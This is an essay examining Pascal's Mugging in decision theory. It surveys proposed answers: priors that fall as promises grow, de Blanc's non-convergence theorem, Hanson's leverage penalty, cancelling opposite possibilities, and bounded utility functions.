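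Many philosophers would reject the idea that she should follow the best policy when it no longer helps her. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a stalemate over functional decision theory, a closely related theory in which an agent chooses as if she were deciding what her decision procedure does wherever it occurs. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on the theory, calls one kind of recommendation it makes "insane", while its supporters insist that the reasoning makes sense. The post suggests that the two sides may be trying to do different things. One theory could be right about which commitments to make and another about what to do at a given moment, but the person in the alley would still have to decide which to act on.

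Kaas suggests that thinking about policies could matter more for the mugging, because a universe big enough to contain 3^^^^3 victims would probably also contain a great many copies of the agent, most of them in ordinary situations with no mugger. If her policy determines what they all do, spending five dollars sensibly also has an enormous total effect. She would have to compare the good she can do through all those copies with the tiny chance that she is the one person whose choice decides the victims' fate. Both sides of the comparison would then include a vast number, and the answer would depend on how unlikely it is for anyone to be in that position.

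## Can the probability fall as fast as the promised payoff rises?

Pascal could maximise expected utility and still keep his wallet if he believed the mugger less as the promises grew. Let *c* be what the wallet is worth to him, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the mugger will deliver *x* if he promises it. Pascal keeps his wallet if *p*(*x*) × *x* is less than *c* for every *x* the mugger can name.

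The probability has to fall fast, as the table shows for a wallet worth 1 Util. Each figure is a promise's expected value in Utils.

| Pascal's probability for a promise of *x* days | 10¹⁰ days | 10²⁰ days | 10⁴⁰ days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶, whatever the promise | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹/√*x* | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 10¹¹ |
| 1/(10*x*) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/*x*^1.5 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |

In the second row, Pascal grows more doubtful each time the promised payoff increases, but he still ends up paying. Only the probabilities in the last two rows protect him, and he needs a reason to hold them other than wanting to keep his wallet.

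### Short descriptions of vast numbers

As the threat to 3^^^^3 people showed, a prior based on description length doesn't meet the condition. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers how large a promise must be to defeat such a prior. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives for five dollars. A formal version of his story must specify the laws of the universe he comes from and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. If this takes 400 bits, the prior is about 10⁻¹²⁰, and paying saves about 10⁻²⁰ lives in expectation.

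Then the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol. The prior would protect the agent only if the description of this offer were about a googol bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the description is only a few dozen bits longer than before. So the mugger can overcome this prior with a number built from just two exponentiations.

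### De Blanc's theorem

The same mismatch makes trouble when there is no mugger. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models an agent who chooses an input and receives an output from an unknown environment. The input stands for an action and the output for what happens as a result. She has tried only finitely many inputs so far. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

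- She gives some probability above zero to every computable environment that fits what she has seen. (An environment is computable if some program could work out each of its outputs.)
- A computable rule can take any program and give a number above zero that the probability of the corresponding environment never falls below. Description-length priors satisfy this.
- Her utilities are unbounded, and a program can find outcomes with utilities of any size, good or bad.

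Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input she hasn't yet tried is a sum over possible environments that doesn't converge.

The proof uses a function that grows too fast for any program to keep up with. Given a numbered list of all programs and an untried input, *B*(*n*) is the largest output that any of the first *n* programs gives for that input, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function *F* can stay above *B* forever. If one did, someone could write a program that finds its own number *m* in the list and outputs *F*(*m*). Then *B*(*m*) would be at least *F*(*m*), which is a contradiction.

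De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis that everything has happened as the agent remembers, but the new input will produce an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. This conversion is mechanical, so by the second assumption a computable function limits how improbable the hypotheses can become. *B* overtakes that function infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a probability times absolute utility of at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

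The input could be paying a mugger or opening a window. An agent of this kind can't conclude that she should keep her wallet or hand it over, because neither option has an expected utility.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent who repeatedly interacts with her environment and chooses among long-term policies. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee her a utility above any level you name, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. If a program can also find perceptions that guarantee a utility below any level you name, every policy's expected utility is undefined. De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if a person cared about seeing her family happy but not about her family. To avoid this result, the agent could drop that assumption,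 exclude some computable environments, or adopt a utility function that no program can compute, but De Blanc says the simplest approach may be to limit utility.

According to LessWrong's page on the mugging, people sometimes take the theorem to show that unbounded utility is always inconsistent, but nobody has demonstrated this. A prior that fell quickly enough as the stakes rose could still protect the agent, but it would have to violate de Blanc's second assumption, so that calculating a minimum probability for a hypothesis would require first working out how much is at stake in it.

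### Waiting to hear the offer

Bostrom's mugger won by getting Pascal to name a probability before the mugger named a reward. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this to a game in which you name a number *n*, I name a number *m*, and I win if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. Few people would agree to go first. Baumann thinks Pascal shouldn't have gone first either, because Pascal has no single probability that covers every promise and should believe a larger promise less.

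*Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* makes the same point in terms of logic. It argues that the probability should depend on the promised amount, so Pascal can't fix the probability before considering the amount. The mugger can truthfully say that for any fixed probability above zero, some reward is large enough to make paying worthwhile. But he needs to show that some reward is large enough given the probability Pascal would assign to *that* reward.

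This is a good objection to the way the mugger bargains, and it isn't ad hoc, because lenders commonly trust a borrower with ten dollars but not with ten million. But it shows only that the probability should fall as the promised payoff rises, and the second row of the table shows that this might not be enough. Hiller and Hasan's version of the story shows that Pascal also can't avoid trouble simply by stating in advance a probability for every payoff.

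*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* raises a more serious difficulty. The mugger would use the same magic for any reward. A borrower may be unable to find ten million dollars, but an Operator who can produce 10¹⁸ happy days can presumably produce 10³⁰ as easily. Let *q* be Pascal's probability that the man is an Operator who would honour any promise, however large. Then Pascal's probability that the man would honour a particular promise must be at least *q*. If those probabilities fall towards zero as the promises grow, *q* must be exactly zero.

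Pascal could reply that every Operator has some limit, even if nobody knows what it is. That view is coherent, but he would have to be completely certain of it, and Baumann's comparison with number games gives him no reason to be.

### A prior in proportion to the offer

Gwern argues in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that the probability should fall in exact proportion as the reward grows. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can keep raising his offer until the agent accepts. If it falls faster, he can divide his offer into small pieces. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the mugger will repay a penny with a dollar. She accepts, because the chance is worth two cents. The mugger makes the same offer 2,000 times and leaves with $20, though she would have refused to hand over $20 for a promise of $2,000. If the probability falls in exact proportion, dividing the offer makes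 no difference.

Suppose the probability depends only on the size of the reward, and is proportional to 1/*x* for a reward of size *x*. A promise 2,000 times smaller is then 2,000 times more likely, so it has the same expected value as the original, and 2,000 such promises are worth 2,000 times as much. In a dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save 3^^^3 lives for five dollars. The agent gives this a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3, which makes the offer worth one expected life. She asks whether he would save a five-hundredth as many for a penny. He agrees, and she buys one expected life for a penny instead of five dollars.

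Gwern may mean that the probability depends on the reward divided by the price. Splitting the offer into smaller ones then makes no difference, but the mugger becomes more believable when he charges more for the same reward. A better answer is that all 2,000 promises come from the same man. If the agent doubts that he would pay $2,000, she should equally doubt that he would pay one dollar 2,000 times. Since she can judge the promises together, splitting the offer gives her no reason to avoid a probability that falls faster than the reward grows.

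Gwern's proposal has the practical advantage of limiting what a gullible agent can lose. Each time a mugger breaks his promise, she becomes a little more suspicious of all such offers, and eventually she refuses them. If a mugger gives her some proof, she can become more trusting again.

Gwern also looks for a non-ad hoc reason to adopt the rule. The number 3^^^^3 has a short description in ordinary mathematical notation but an enormous one in other languages. Gwern suggests that averaging over all languages would give a description about 3^^^^3 symbols long. But an agent who is unsure which language to use should average the probabilities, not the lengths. If she trusts two languages equally, and a hypothesis has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in one and practically zero in the other, the average is still about half of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. And if the description really were 3^^^^3 bits long, the prior would be 2 to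 the power of minus 3^^^^3, which falls much faster than in proportion to the payoff. So this argument doesn't support Gwern's rule, and the main remaining reason to adopt it is that it stops the mugger.

### Charging for computation

Another proposal divides each hypothesis's probability under the description-length prior by the number of steps its program takes to run. Simulating *N* people takes at least *N* steps, so a hypothesis on which *N* lives are at stake has its probability divided by at least *N*. Its contribution to the expected number of lives therefore can't exceed its original probability, however large *N* is. This also works for promises of happy days, since a longer life takes longer to simulate.

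This prior prompted Yudkowsky's worry in *Pascal's Mugging* that the galaxies might be a painted backdrop. Suppose simulating real galaxies takes 10³⁰ times as many steps as showing us the same lights on a backdrop. The backdrop would then be more probable unless its program was at least 100 bits longer. Better telescopes wouldn't help us tell the two apart, because both hypotheses predict the same observations.

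Unlike Gwern's rule, this is plainly a claim about the world, that worlds requiring a lot of computation are rare. Someone might believe it if she thought our universe ran on a machine with limited computing time. But astronomers have repeatedly found the universe to be larger than they had thought, and an agent with this prior would have resisted each of those findings, which seems a serious drawback to accept just to turn away a mugger.

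### Hanson's leverage penalty

In an October 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the agent should doubt her own importance rather than the size of the world. Many people might be in danger somewhere, but it would be surprising if their fate depended on what one particular stranger told her. Yudkowsky calls the resulting reduction in the prior a leverage penalty.

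Suppose a world has a billion and one people, and one of them holds a switch that decides whether the other billion live. Before you know anything about yourself, the chance that you hold the switch is about one in a billion. The expected number of lives that depend on you is therefore a billion times one in a billion, or about one. It would still be about one if the world were larger and the switch still decided whether everyone else lived.

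Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that a world contains an Operator with *N* captives, whose lives depend on whether one person hands over a wallet. The chance that such a world exists and that he is that person is 10⁻¹⁶ × 1/*N*. Multiplying by *N* lives gives an expected 10⁻¹⁶ lives saved, whatever number the mugger names. Yudkowsky allows for shared responsibility by supposing that up to ten people might decide a person's fate, on up to ten occasions. This raises the result by at most a factor of a hundred.

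The penalty has support that doesn't depend on Pascal's Mugging. As a matter of counting, only a few people in any finite world can each control the fates of almost everyone else. It is more debatable whether you should initially assume that you are equally likely to be anyone in that world, but people had reasons to discuss that question before anyone thought of the mugger.

Hanson's argument counts other people, while Bostrom's mugger promises extra days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky notes that the same reasoning works if we count points in a network of causes instead of people. If Pascal lives for 10¹⁸ days, very few of them can be days on which he decides whether he gets the rest.

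Gwern objects that the penalty would make us absurdly pessimistic about ordinary problems. Billions or trillions of future people may have to live with global warming, so we would have to start by believing we had only a one in billions or trillions chance of being able to affect it. Gwern also points out that in an infinite universe everyone might be able to affect any number of people, and doesn't think a theory of rationality should depend on what cosmologists currently believe about the size of the universe.

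*Pascal's Muggle* answers the first objection with an example in which much more is at stake. Suppose that the galaxies we can reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that whether they do depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and your eyes send your brain roughly a megabit every second, so looking around the room should be enough to convince you that you are on Earth at the beginning of this history. Yudkowsky's only comment on the infinite universe is that if the trouble starts when we bring in infinity, infinity may be the cause.

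His first answer seems incomplete. From what you see, you can infer that you live early, but not that anyone will ever fill the galaxies. A history in which humanity spreads and there are 10⁸⁰ centuries of life fits everything you can observe, and so does one in which humanity dies out after 10¹¹. If you divide each history's prior equally among its centuries, your own century gets a share 10⁶⁹ times larger in the short history. You would then have to be almost certain that humanity will never spread. Shulman made a similar complaint about Karnofsky's normal prior. Yudkowsky himself worried that his proposal might have crazy implications for reasoning about one's place in the world.

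### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky's main objection to a severe penalty is that it can make an agent impossible to persuade. In his story, the mugger offers to do a googolplex lives' worth of good for five dollars. You refuse because you think the chance of your having so much influence is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes, and a fiery gap opens in the sky. He asks again, and you say that even this isn't enough evidence to overcome such a low probability.

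If you assign a prior of one in a googolplex to the mugger's claim that he will save a googolplex people if you pay, you are right by your own standards to dismiss it whatever he shows you. To overcome that prior, he would have to show you something a googolplex times more likely if his claim is true than if it is false. No experience can meet that standard, because the chance that your neurons rearranged themselves by accident and produced the same experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. Even with very generous assumptions, Yudkowsky puts the strongest evidence a person could receive in a century at 10^(10²⁶) to one, far short of a googolplex, which is 10^(10¹⁰⁰). You could still come to believe that the mugger controls the simulation you live in.

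A few days later in the story, a colleague at your physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data exactly. You work out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations that support a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so their fate depends on us. You have already ruled out having that much influence, so you tell her the equations must be wrong.

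This is harder to accept than the scene in the alley, because your colleague has ordinary scientific evidence. You are rejecting the physics because of how many people it might allow to exist. Hanson's version of the penalty may let you accept the equations, but only if you are almost certain that the googolplex people will never live, or that you aren't where you seem to be.

A coherent agent cannot fully avoid the Muggle's position if her prior protects her from every offer. Before she sees the sky open, her probability that a promise of *x* will be kept is less than *c*/*x*. If she thought there was a one in a billion chance of seeing this, then by the rules of probability, seeing it can raise her probability for the promise by a factor of at most a billion, so for a large enough *x* that probability remains negligible.

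### Paying a man you don't believe

But she might still pay. Suppose she gives the mugger one chance in 3^^^3 of saving 3^^^3 lives, and the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. Her probability rises to 10⁹/3^^^3, and paying is now worth a billion lives in expectation. Her decision depends on the strength of his evidence but not the size of his promise, since her prior would have been proportionally lower if he had promised 3^^^4 lives.

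Yudkowsky thinks paying is less stupid than refusing, but he finds the reasoning suspiciously clever. It makes him nervous that she hands over five dollars while still practically certain it will do no good.

He himself would refuse at first, then pay when the sky opened and admit that his prior had probably been wrong. If he had given a hypothesis a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence of ten billion to one in its favour, he would question both the evidence and the reasoning behind his first estimate, rather than simply updating to 10⁻⁹⁰. Someone whose probabilities are well calibrated should almost never see such strong evidence for a hypothesis they considered so unlikely.

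The mugger can reply that if Yudkowsky knows he would take the claim seriously after seeing the sky open, he must already give it some probability. Suppose he thinks the sky has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening, and would then give the claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. The claim must then have a probability of at least 10⁻¹² now, which is high enough that he should pay to save a googolplex lives without waiting for the sky to open.

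Yudkowsky agrees that his position is incoherent, but defends it as a consequence of limited computing power. Someone who accepts a set of mathematical axioms won't know everything that follows from them. She might give a theorem a 50 per cent chance of being true, then see a lemma from which it obviously follows and give the lemma and the theorem together 90 per cent. Strictly, she should never have given the theorem alone less than 90 per cent, but she hadn't seen the connection. In the same way, seeing a miracle might show Yudkowsky that he had misjudged the mugger's story, even though imagining one doesn't.

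This is a reasonable description of how a person with limited abilities learns, and she should be able to reconsider a bad estimate. But it protects her only while she declines to draw a conclusion that the mugger has just spelled out, whereas the mathematician draws the conclusion once she has seen the lemma. The defence also needs a rule for when to abandon a prior and when to keep updating it, and Yudkowsky concedes that this part of his proposal isn't fully specified.

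*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017) also recommends refusing at first and paying after the miracle, but calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack". Its author thinks the mugger's incentives justify the change, since paying for mere stories encourages liars, but a man who can tear open the sky has no need to lie for five dollars. A commenter replied that without a penalty, even a tiny probability of a googolplex lives outweighs such incentives. The author answered that people in all the other worlds at stake face similar choices, and they can't all be able to save so many lives. That answer seems to restate Hanson's argument in different terms.

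Some people are willing to accept the disbelief in order to refuse the mugger. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that, given Beckstead and Thomas's results, extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken is the most promising way to justify keeping your wallet. It also acknowledges that such an agent might still take some long shots, and that later evidence could cause trouble.

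### What would make the penalty true?

A leverage penalty on its own doesn't make expected utilities converge. If the agent gives a probability of 1/*N* to saving *N* lives, for every *N*, then each possibility contributes one expected life, and the sum over all of them is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complexity. A hypothesis that takes *k* bits to describe and puts *N* lives at stake gets a prior of about 2⁻ᵏ/*N*. Multiplying by *N* leaves 2⁻ᵏ, and under the usual way of encoding programs these terms sum to at most 1.

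Combining the two penalties works mathematically, but Yudkowsky asks what it would mean for the combination to be true. A probability is supposed to describe how the world might be, and he worries that the penalties have nothing to do with each other. The best picture he can find is a multiverse containing every mathematically possible world. Each world has an amount of reality that depends on how simple it is, and this amount is divided among everything inside it, so each person in a world of 3^^^3 people is only a tiny bit real. He calls this quantity "magical reality fluid" so that nobody will mistake the phrase for an explanation.

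If the world were like that, the agent's refusal would follow from an accurate view of her place in it. But we have little reason to think it is, and Yudkowsky says the picture appeals partly because it makes the sums converge. He still couldn't find a better prior to build into an AI. When he published the proposal, he called the problem "semi-open", and he later changed this to "wide-open".

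## Do opposite possibilities cancel the mugger's offer?

An agent who has no good reason to make her probabilities fall as promises grow can still ask what she might gain by refusing. Bostrom's Pascal assumed that nothing offset the mugger's offer, so he compared a tiny chance of 10¹⁸ happy days with only the wallet in his pocket. Hiller and Hasan think, however, that for every remote chance of a reward for paying, there is an equal chance of an equal reward for keeping the wallet. If they are right, an agent can maximise expected utility, put no limit on her utility, and still refuse.

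### Four bad answers

Their Pascal comes to this view only after he has tried four ways of answering the mugger's question about probability:

- He can give a probability that never drops below some figure above zero, however large the promise. The mugger then promises enough to outweigh it.
- He can give a probability that falls in step with the promise. His first formula did this, until the mugger's 2ˣ colleagues turned the offer into a kind of St Petersburg game.
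- He can give a probability that falls exponentially faster than the promise grows, and change it whenever the mugger describes some new power.
- He can decline to give any probabilities.

Pascal could keep his wallet by revising the formula or declining to answer, but the mugger called both responses ad hoc. Lowering a probability after learning something new is not ad hoc in itself, and the mugger allows it early in the dialogue. Pascal protests that he is doing this, since he had assumed there were no colleagues. The mugger answers that the colleagues don't break the terms of the deal and that Pascal could have thought of them earlier.

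Declining to assign probabilities is no better, because a probability distribution is just an assessment of how likely various things are. Worrying about what a stranger will do with that assessment is not a reason to avoid making it.

### A stranger in the alley

As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a Mysterious Stranger asks everyone to imagine that Pascal refuses. In this scenario, the mugger walks away, and a colleague then gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused.

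The mugger calls the Stranger's story outlandish. But Pascal included the mugger's story in his calculation because he wouldn't give zero probability to anything possible, and the same reasoning applies to the Stranger's story. The Stranger asks the mugger for a probability distribution over everything Pascal might receive if he declines the offer. The mugger complains that there are too many outcomes to think of and that the question is unfair.

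Suppose Pascal gives each story one chance in 10 quadrillion. With the wallet worth 1 Util, as in Bostrom's version, the two options come to:

Paying: 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 Utils

Refusing: (10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) + 1 = 101 Utils

Refusing is now better by exactly the value of the wallet. Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once an agent has included it in her calculation, either by itself or as part of a long series. In their view, the mugger tricks Pascal by making the remote rewards for paying salient while Pascal overlooks the remote rewards for refusing.

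The mugger points out that a story with two independent miracles must be less likely than a story with only one of them, so Pascal can't say, as he is tempted to, that all stories that break the laws of nature are equally unlikely. The Stranger then makes the more careful claim that each remote result of paying has a counterpart among the remote results of refusing, with the same probability and value. For example, if the mugger takes the wallet home, it is as likely to grow wings and land in his sink as it is to grow wings and land in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it.

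This also deals with the 2ˣ colleagues, since each one who might reward payment has a counterpart who might reward refusal. But here Hiller and Hasan go slightly beyond the classical decision theory they want to save. Both options now have infinite expected utility, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. To conclude that he should refuse, Pascal must cancel the matching possibilities before adding anything up. This extra principle seems reasonable, because two options that offer the same chances of the same rewards should be equally good.

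Pascal wonders whether opposite possibilities also cancel in the St Petersburg game. If he saw fifty heads in a row, he would be more worried that he had gone mad or was living in a faulty simulation than excited about his winnings. Perhaps he would then be just as likely to get the prize however the coins fell. In the version of the game where each possible result adds a dollar to the expected value, cancelling everything after the fiftieth flip would make a ticket worth $50.

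### Small risks that have no counterpart

Hiller and Hasan don't want to give people a general excuse to ignore small risks. In their example, Pascal drives to work in a car whose greenhouse gas emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse. The emissions also have a slight chance of making it better, but harm is more likely, so the two possibilities don't cancel. Pascal takes the risk into account and drives anyway because he needs to get to his job, though he admits he may be a bit selfish.

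The mugger then suggests that he might be about to knock Pascal out. He could do it in 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on, each with a tiny chance. If Pascal can set aside tiny chances, he seems to have no reason to step back. Pascal replies that stepping back lowers the total chance of a blow. The mugger objects that Pascal should be able to assess each possibility separately. The Stranger's better answer is that a blow at *any* of those instants is less likely if Pascal moves away, so none of them has a counterpart that cancels it. However finely Pascal divides the time, he should still step back. Simple probability discounting failed this test in the case of the ten happy years.

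Cancelling also helps with a pair of cases from Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*. In one, a warlord will release her medicine if you pay her and it snows in Los Angeles. In the other, a shifty man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by casting a spell. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, yet he would accept the warlord's and refuse the man's.

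The warlord may be lying and could, as Kaczmarek notes, dump the medicine in the ocean whatever the weather. That makes paying her less valuable, but it doesn't give you a reason to refuse. The possibilities would cancel only if she were just as likely to release the medicine because you *hadn't* paid, and nothing suggests that she is. It is easier to believe that refusing the shifty man might set off his spell, because we have no idea how such spells work. Kaczmarek's explanation is instead that an agent may ignore outcomes that fit only models of the world she hardly believes.

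### A man with a gun

Many people who have never read Hiller and Hasan make a similar argument. The blog post *re pascals mugging* (2023) gives the promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days the same probability as 1,000 quadrillion miserable days that Pascal would suffer *after* handing over his wallet. Under the reversal test proposed on the EA Forum, when someone gives you an argument for an action, you check whether equally good reasoning supports the opposite action, and if it does, you ignore both arguments. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* wrote that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause near-infinite suffering outside the simulation we live in, but it could just as easily save lives, so he doesn't refrain from typing it.

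The opposite possibility has to be equally likely to cancel a threat. Suppose an armed robber says he will shoot you unless you hand over your wallet. The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* first makes this threat, and drops it only because he has forgotten his gun. You should pay the armed robber even though you can imagine one who shoots only people who pay, because robbers like that are much rarer than the ordinary kind. If your chance of being shot is 20 per cent when you refuse and 2 per cent when you pay, the opposite possibility weakens the case for paying only slightly. Anyone can invent an opposite possibility for any argument, so an agent who ignored every argument that had one would also ignore the argument for keeping her fire insurance.

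The mugger gives Pascal some evidence just by speaking, even though we know nothing about Operators of the Seventh Dimension and a lot about ordinary robbers and guns. One commenter answered the QWERTYUIOP example by noting that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another objected that Yudkowsky's mugger claims not to be an ordinary person. If that is true, what we know about people may not apply to him, and if it is false, he has opened with a lie for profit. A third replied that the mugger would still be a sapient being, whose words should have at least some connection with his actions. This seems right, because a man who is lying about his powers can't deliver anything whether you pay or refuse, so your decision depends on what he would do if he had them.

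Another comment describes an unarmed mugger who demands $10 for not killing you and claims to have a friend, a professional sniper, who is probably watching. You can't check whether the sniper exists, but if she does, she is surely more likely to shoot you for refusing than for paying. So the opposite possibility may fail to cancel a threat even when you can't check the threat and think it is probably a bluff.

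### Why would an Operator want a wallet?

Hiller and Hasan also treat the mugger's request as evidence against him. A being who could grant any possible wish is far less likely than a swindler to ask for Pascal's 10 livres. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the request should therefore make Pascal more doubtful that he has met such a being.

Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 billion that a man he sees in the alley is an Operator. One ordinary man in 1,000 would tell this story to get a wallet, but only one Operator in a million would. Once the man has told it, the chance that he is an Operator falls to about:

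(10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶) / 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹³

Hiller and Hasan conclude that the mugger's testimony shouldn't increase Pascal's confidence in what he says. This is right about the mugger's powers, but Pascal also has to consider the deal. Suppose that every Operator who asks for a wallet keeps his promise. Before the man spoke, the chance that he was an Operator was 10⁻¹⁰, and the chance that an Operator would give Pascal happy days for his wallet was 10⁻⁶, so the chance that he was an Operator who would trade was 10⁻¹⁶. Now that he has asked, it is 10⁻¹³. The request makes it a thousand times more likely that he is an Operator who will trade, even though it makes it a thousand times less likely that he is an Operator.

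If some Operators ask for wallets and then reward only the people who refuse, the mugger's request raises the probability that he is one of them by the same factor as it raises the probability that he rewards people who hand theirs over. Pascal therefore can't learn from the request which kind of Operator is more common, which he needs to know to decide whether the possibilities cancel.

### One part in a million

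The many-muggers argument is modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did, and later critics added a god who saves only sceptics. Yudkowsky accepts this objection to the original Wager, citing "an Allah for every Christ" and a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. But he doesn't think it works for finite rewards, where a tiny difference in probability can decide the choice.

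Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, argues that small differences in probability matter even when the rewards are infinite. Suppose an urn holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one, and you can choose between a ticket that wins if you draw a black marble and a ticket that wins if you draw the white one. The ticket for black is clearly better, and it remains better if the prize is infinite happiness, although both tickets then have infinite expected utility. Duncan therefore gives salvation an enormous finite value *H*. If *a* is the probability of a god who saves only Christians and *b* the probability of a god who saves only sceptics, Christian belief is better by roughly *H* × (*a* − *b*). Since *H* can be as large as you like, belief is for practical purposes the better choice whenever *a* is even slightly greater than *b*.

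The mugger can use a slight difference in the same way. Suppose he promises 10³⁰ happy days. Pascal thinks that refusing gives him a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of that reward, and that paying gives him a chance one part in a million higher. Apart from the cost of the wallet, paying is then better by:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10³⁰ = 10⁸ Utils

To keep his wallet, Pascal needs the two chances to match more and more closely as the promise grows:

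| Happy days promised | Value of a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of them | Largest advantage to paying that still lets Pascal refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 100 Utils | 1 per cent |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ Utils | 1 part in 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁴ Utils | 1 part in 10⁸⁴ |

A rough balance between the chances of opposite outcomes would protect Pascal from Bostrom's mugger, who offered 10¹⁸ happy days of life. But if the mugger can promise any finite number of days, the chances must balance exactly, unless the difference between them shrinks as fast as the promise grows.

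A slight difference in favour of refusing would also cause trouble. If refusing were one part in a million more likely to bring the 10³⁰ days, Pascal would have to keep his wallet even at gunpoint. Living another 50 happy years would be worth only 18,250 Utils to him, far less than the 10⁸ he would expect to gain by refusing.

### Is the balance exact?

The Stranger grants that some of the possibilities may objectively be more likely than others, but thinks Pascal has no reason to put a higher total value on one set than on the other. He also concedes that if the totals differed, Pascal might have to take the offer.

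The claim is quite convincing for QWERTYUIOP. We have no evidence that typing those letters would save or end distant lives, and the two hypotheses seem equally simple. In the alley, the evidence isn't symmetrical, because the man asked for payment and promised to reward it. Some considerations favor refusing. For example, an Operator might be testing whether Pascal is gullible, and might reward him for refusing. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if these considerations balanced the man's promise to fourteen decimal places.

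Exact equality therefore looks like a stipulation. If Pascal assumes it because it lets him keep his wallet, the mugger can repeat his complaint about the second formula. But Pascal has a better reply this time, because people often treat possibilities as equally likely in ordinary cases where they can't tell them apart, as when they bet on an unfamiliar die. The reply works only while he has no evidence that favours either side, and the mugger can easily give him some. He could borrow one livre and bring back two the next morning, as promised. That would suggest that he keeps his word *if* he is an Operator, though it would hardly suggest that he is one.

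### If nobody knows which way it tips

Duncan doesn't claim that his gods are equally likely. He thinks scripture is very weak evidence for the god who saves Christians. But a god who provided too little evidence for Christianity and then saved only Christians would be morally worse than one who saved people for respecting the lack of evidence, and this favours the god who saves sceptics. Duncan thinks the two probabilities differ by at most a tiny fraction of a percentage point, too little for people to tell which is higher. He concludes that the Wager is indeterminate and favours neither belief nor unbelief.

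Pascal could likewise say that he can't weigh the mugger's promise against the possibility of a secret test precisely enough to know whether paying or refusing is more likely to bring him the reward. If so, the argument for paying fails, because it depends on paying being the better option. But he can't show that refusing is better either. Suppose that, for all he can tell, the advantage could be anywhere from one part in a million for paying to one part in a million for refusing. With 10³⁰ days at stake, the value of paying is then between 10⁸ and −10⁸ Utils, and the 1 Util he would lose with his wallet makes no practical difference.

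A strict expected-utility maximiser can't leave the question open in this way. She has a definite probability for every outcome, so she must average all the advantages she thinks possible. The offer cancels if the average is exactly zero. Otherwise, a large enough promise will make the average decide what she does. So she still needs an exact balance, but now in her own uncertainty.

An agent who does leave it open could adopt a further rule of setting the remote possibilities aside when she can't tell which option they favour, and deciding on the remaining considerations, such as the value of her wallet. This rule is sensible, and she would need it even if nobody ever mugged her. Insuring a house could also have vast, obscure effects on the distant future, and without a rule like this she couldn't say that insuring it was better than leaving it uninsured. Hiller and Hasan think that at least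 some of the remote risks to humanity in Balfour's story cancel, but don't claim that all do. For the others, she would have to decide how poorly she must understand a risk before she may leave it out, and expected-utility theory doesn't provide a threshold.

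## Does a limit on utility solve the problem?

Opposite possibilities had to balance exactly because the mugger could promise any amount. If there is a limit to how much an outcome can be worth to the agent, there is also a limit to how much the mugger can offer her. A utility function is bounded if the utilities of all outcomes lie between two fixed numbers. An agent with such a function can give the mugger's story the same probability as before, maximise expected utility in every decision, and still keep her wallet.

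### A bounded function at work

Suppose Pascal's utility for *n* happy days of life is:

*u*(*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 10⁶)

A million days, or about 2,700 years, has a utility of ½, and no number of days reaches a utility of 1. More days are always better, but each extra day adds less than the one before.

Pascal expects 10,000 more happy days and values his wallet as much as one of them. Losing it would lower his utility by about 10⁻⁶. The best possible reward would raise his utility by only 0.99, so a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of any reward is worth less than 10⁻¹⁶. That is at most about a ten-billionth of the utility he would lose by giving up the wallet, whether the mugger promises 10¹⁸ days or 3^^^^3.

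With a limit on his utility, Pascal needs no special rule for muggers, and evidence can still change his mind. If the mugger performed enough miracles to raise the probability above about one in a million, a large enough promise would be worth a day to him. The limit also hardly changes his everyday decisions, because his utility is nearly proportional to the number of days over a human lifetime. The last day of a 30,000-day life is worth 94 per cent as much to him as the first.

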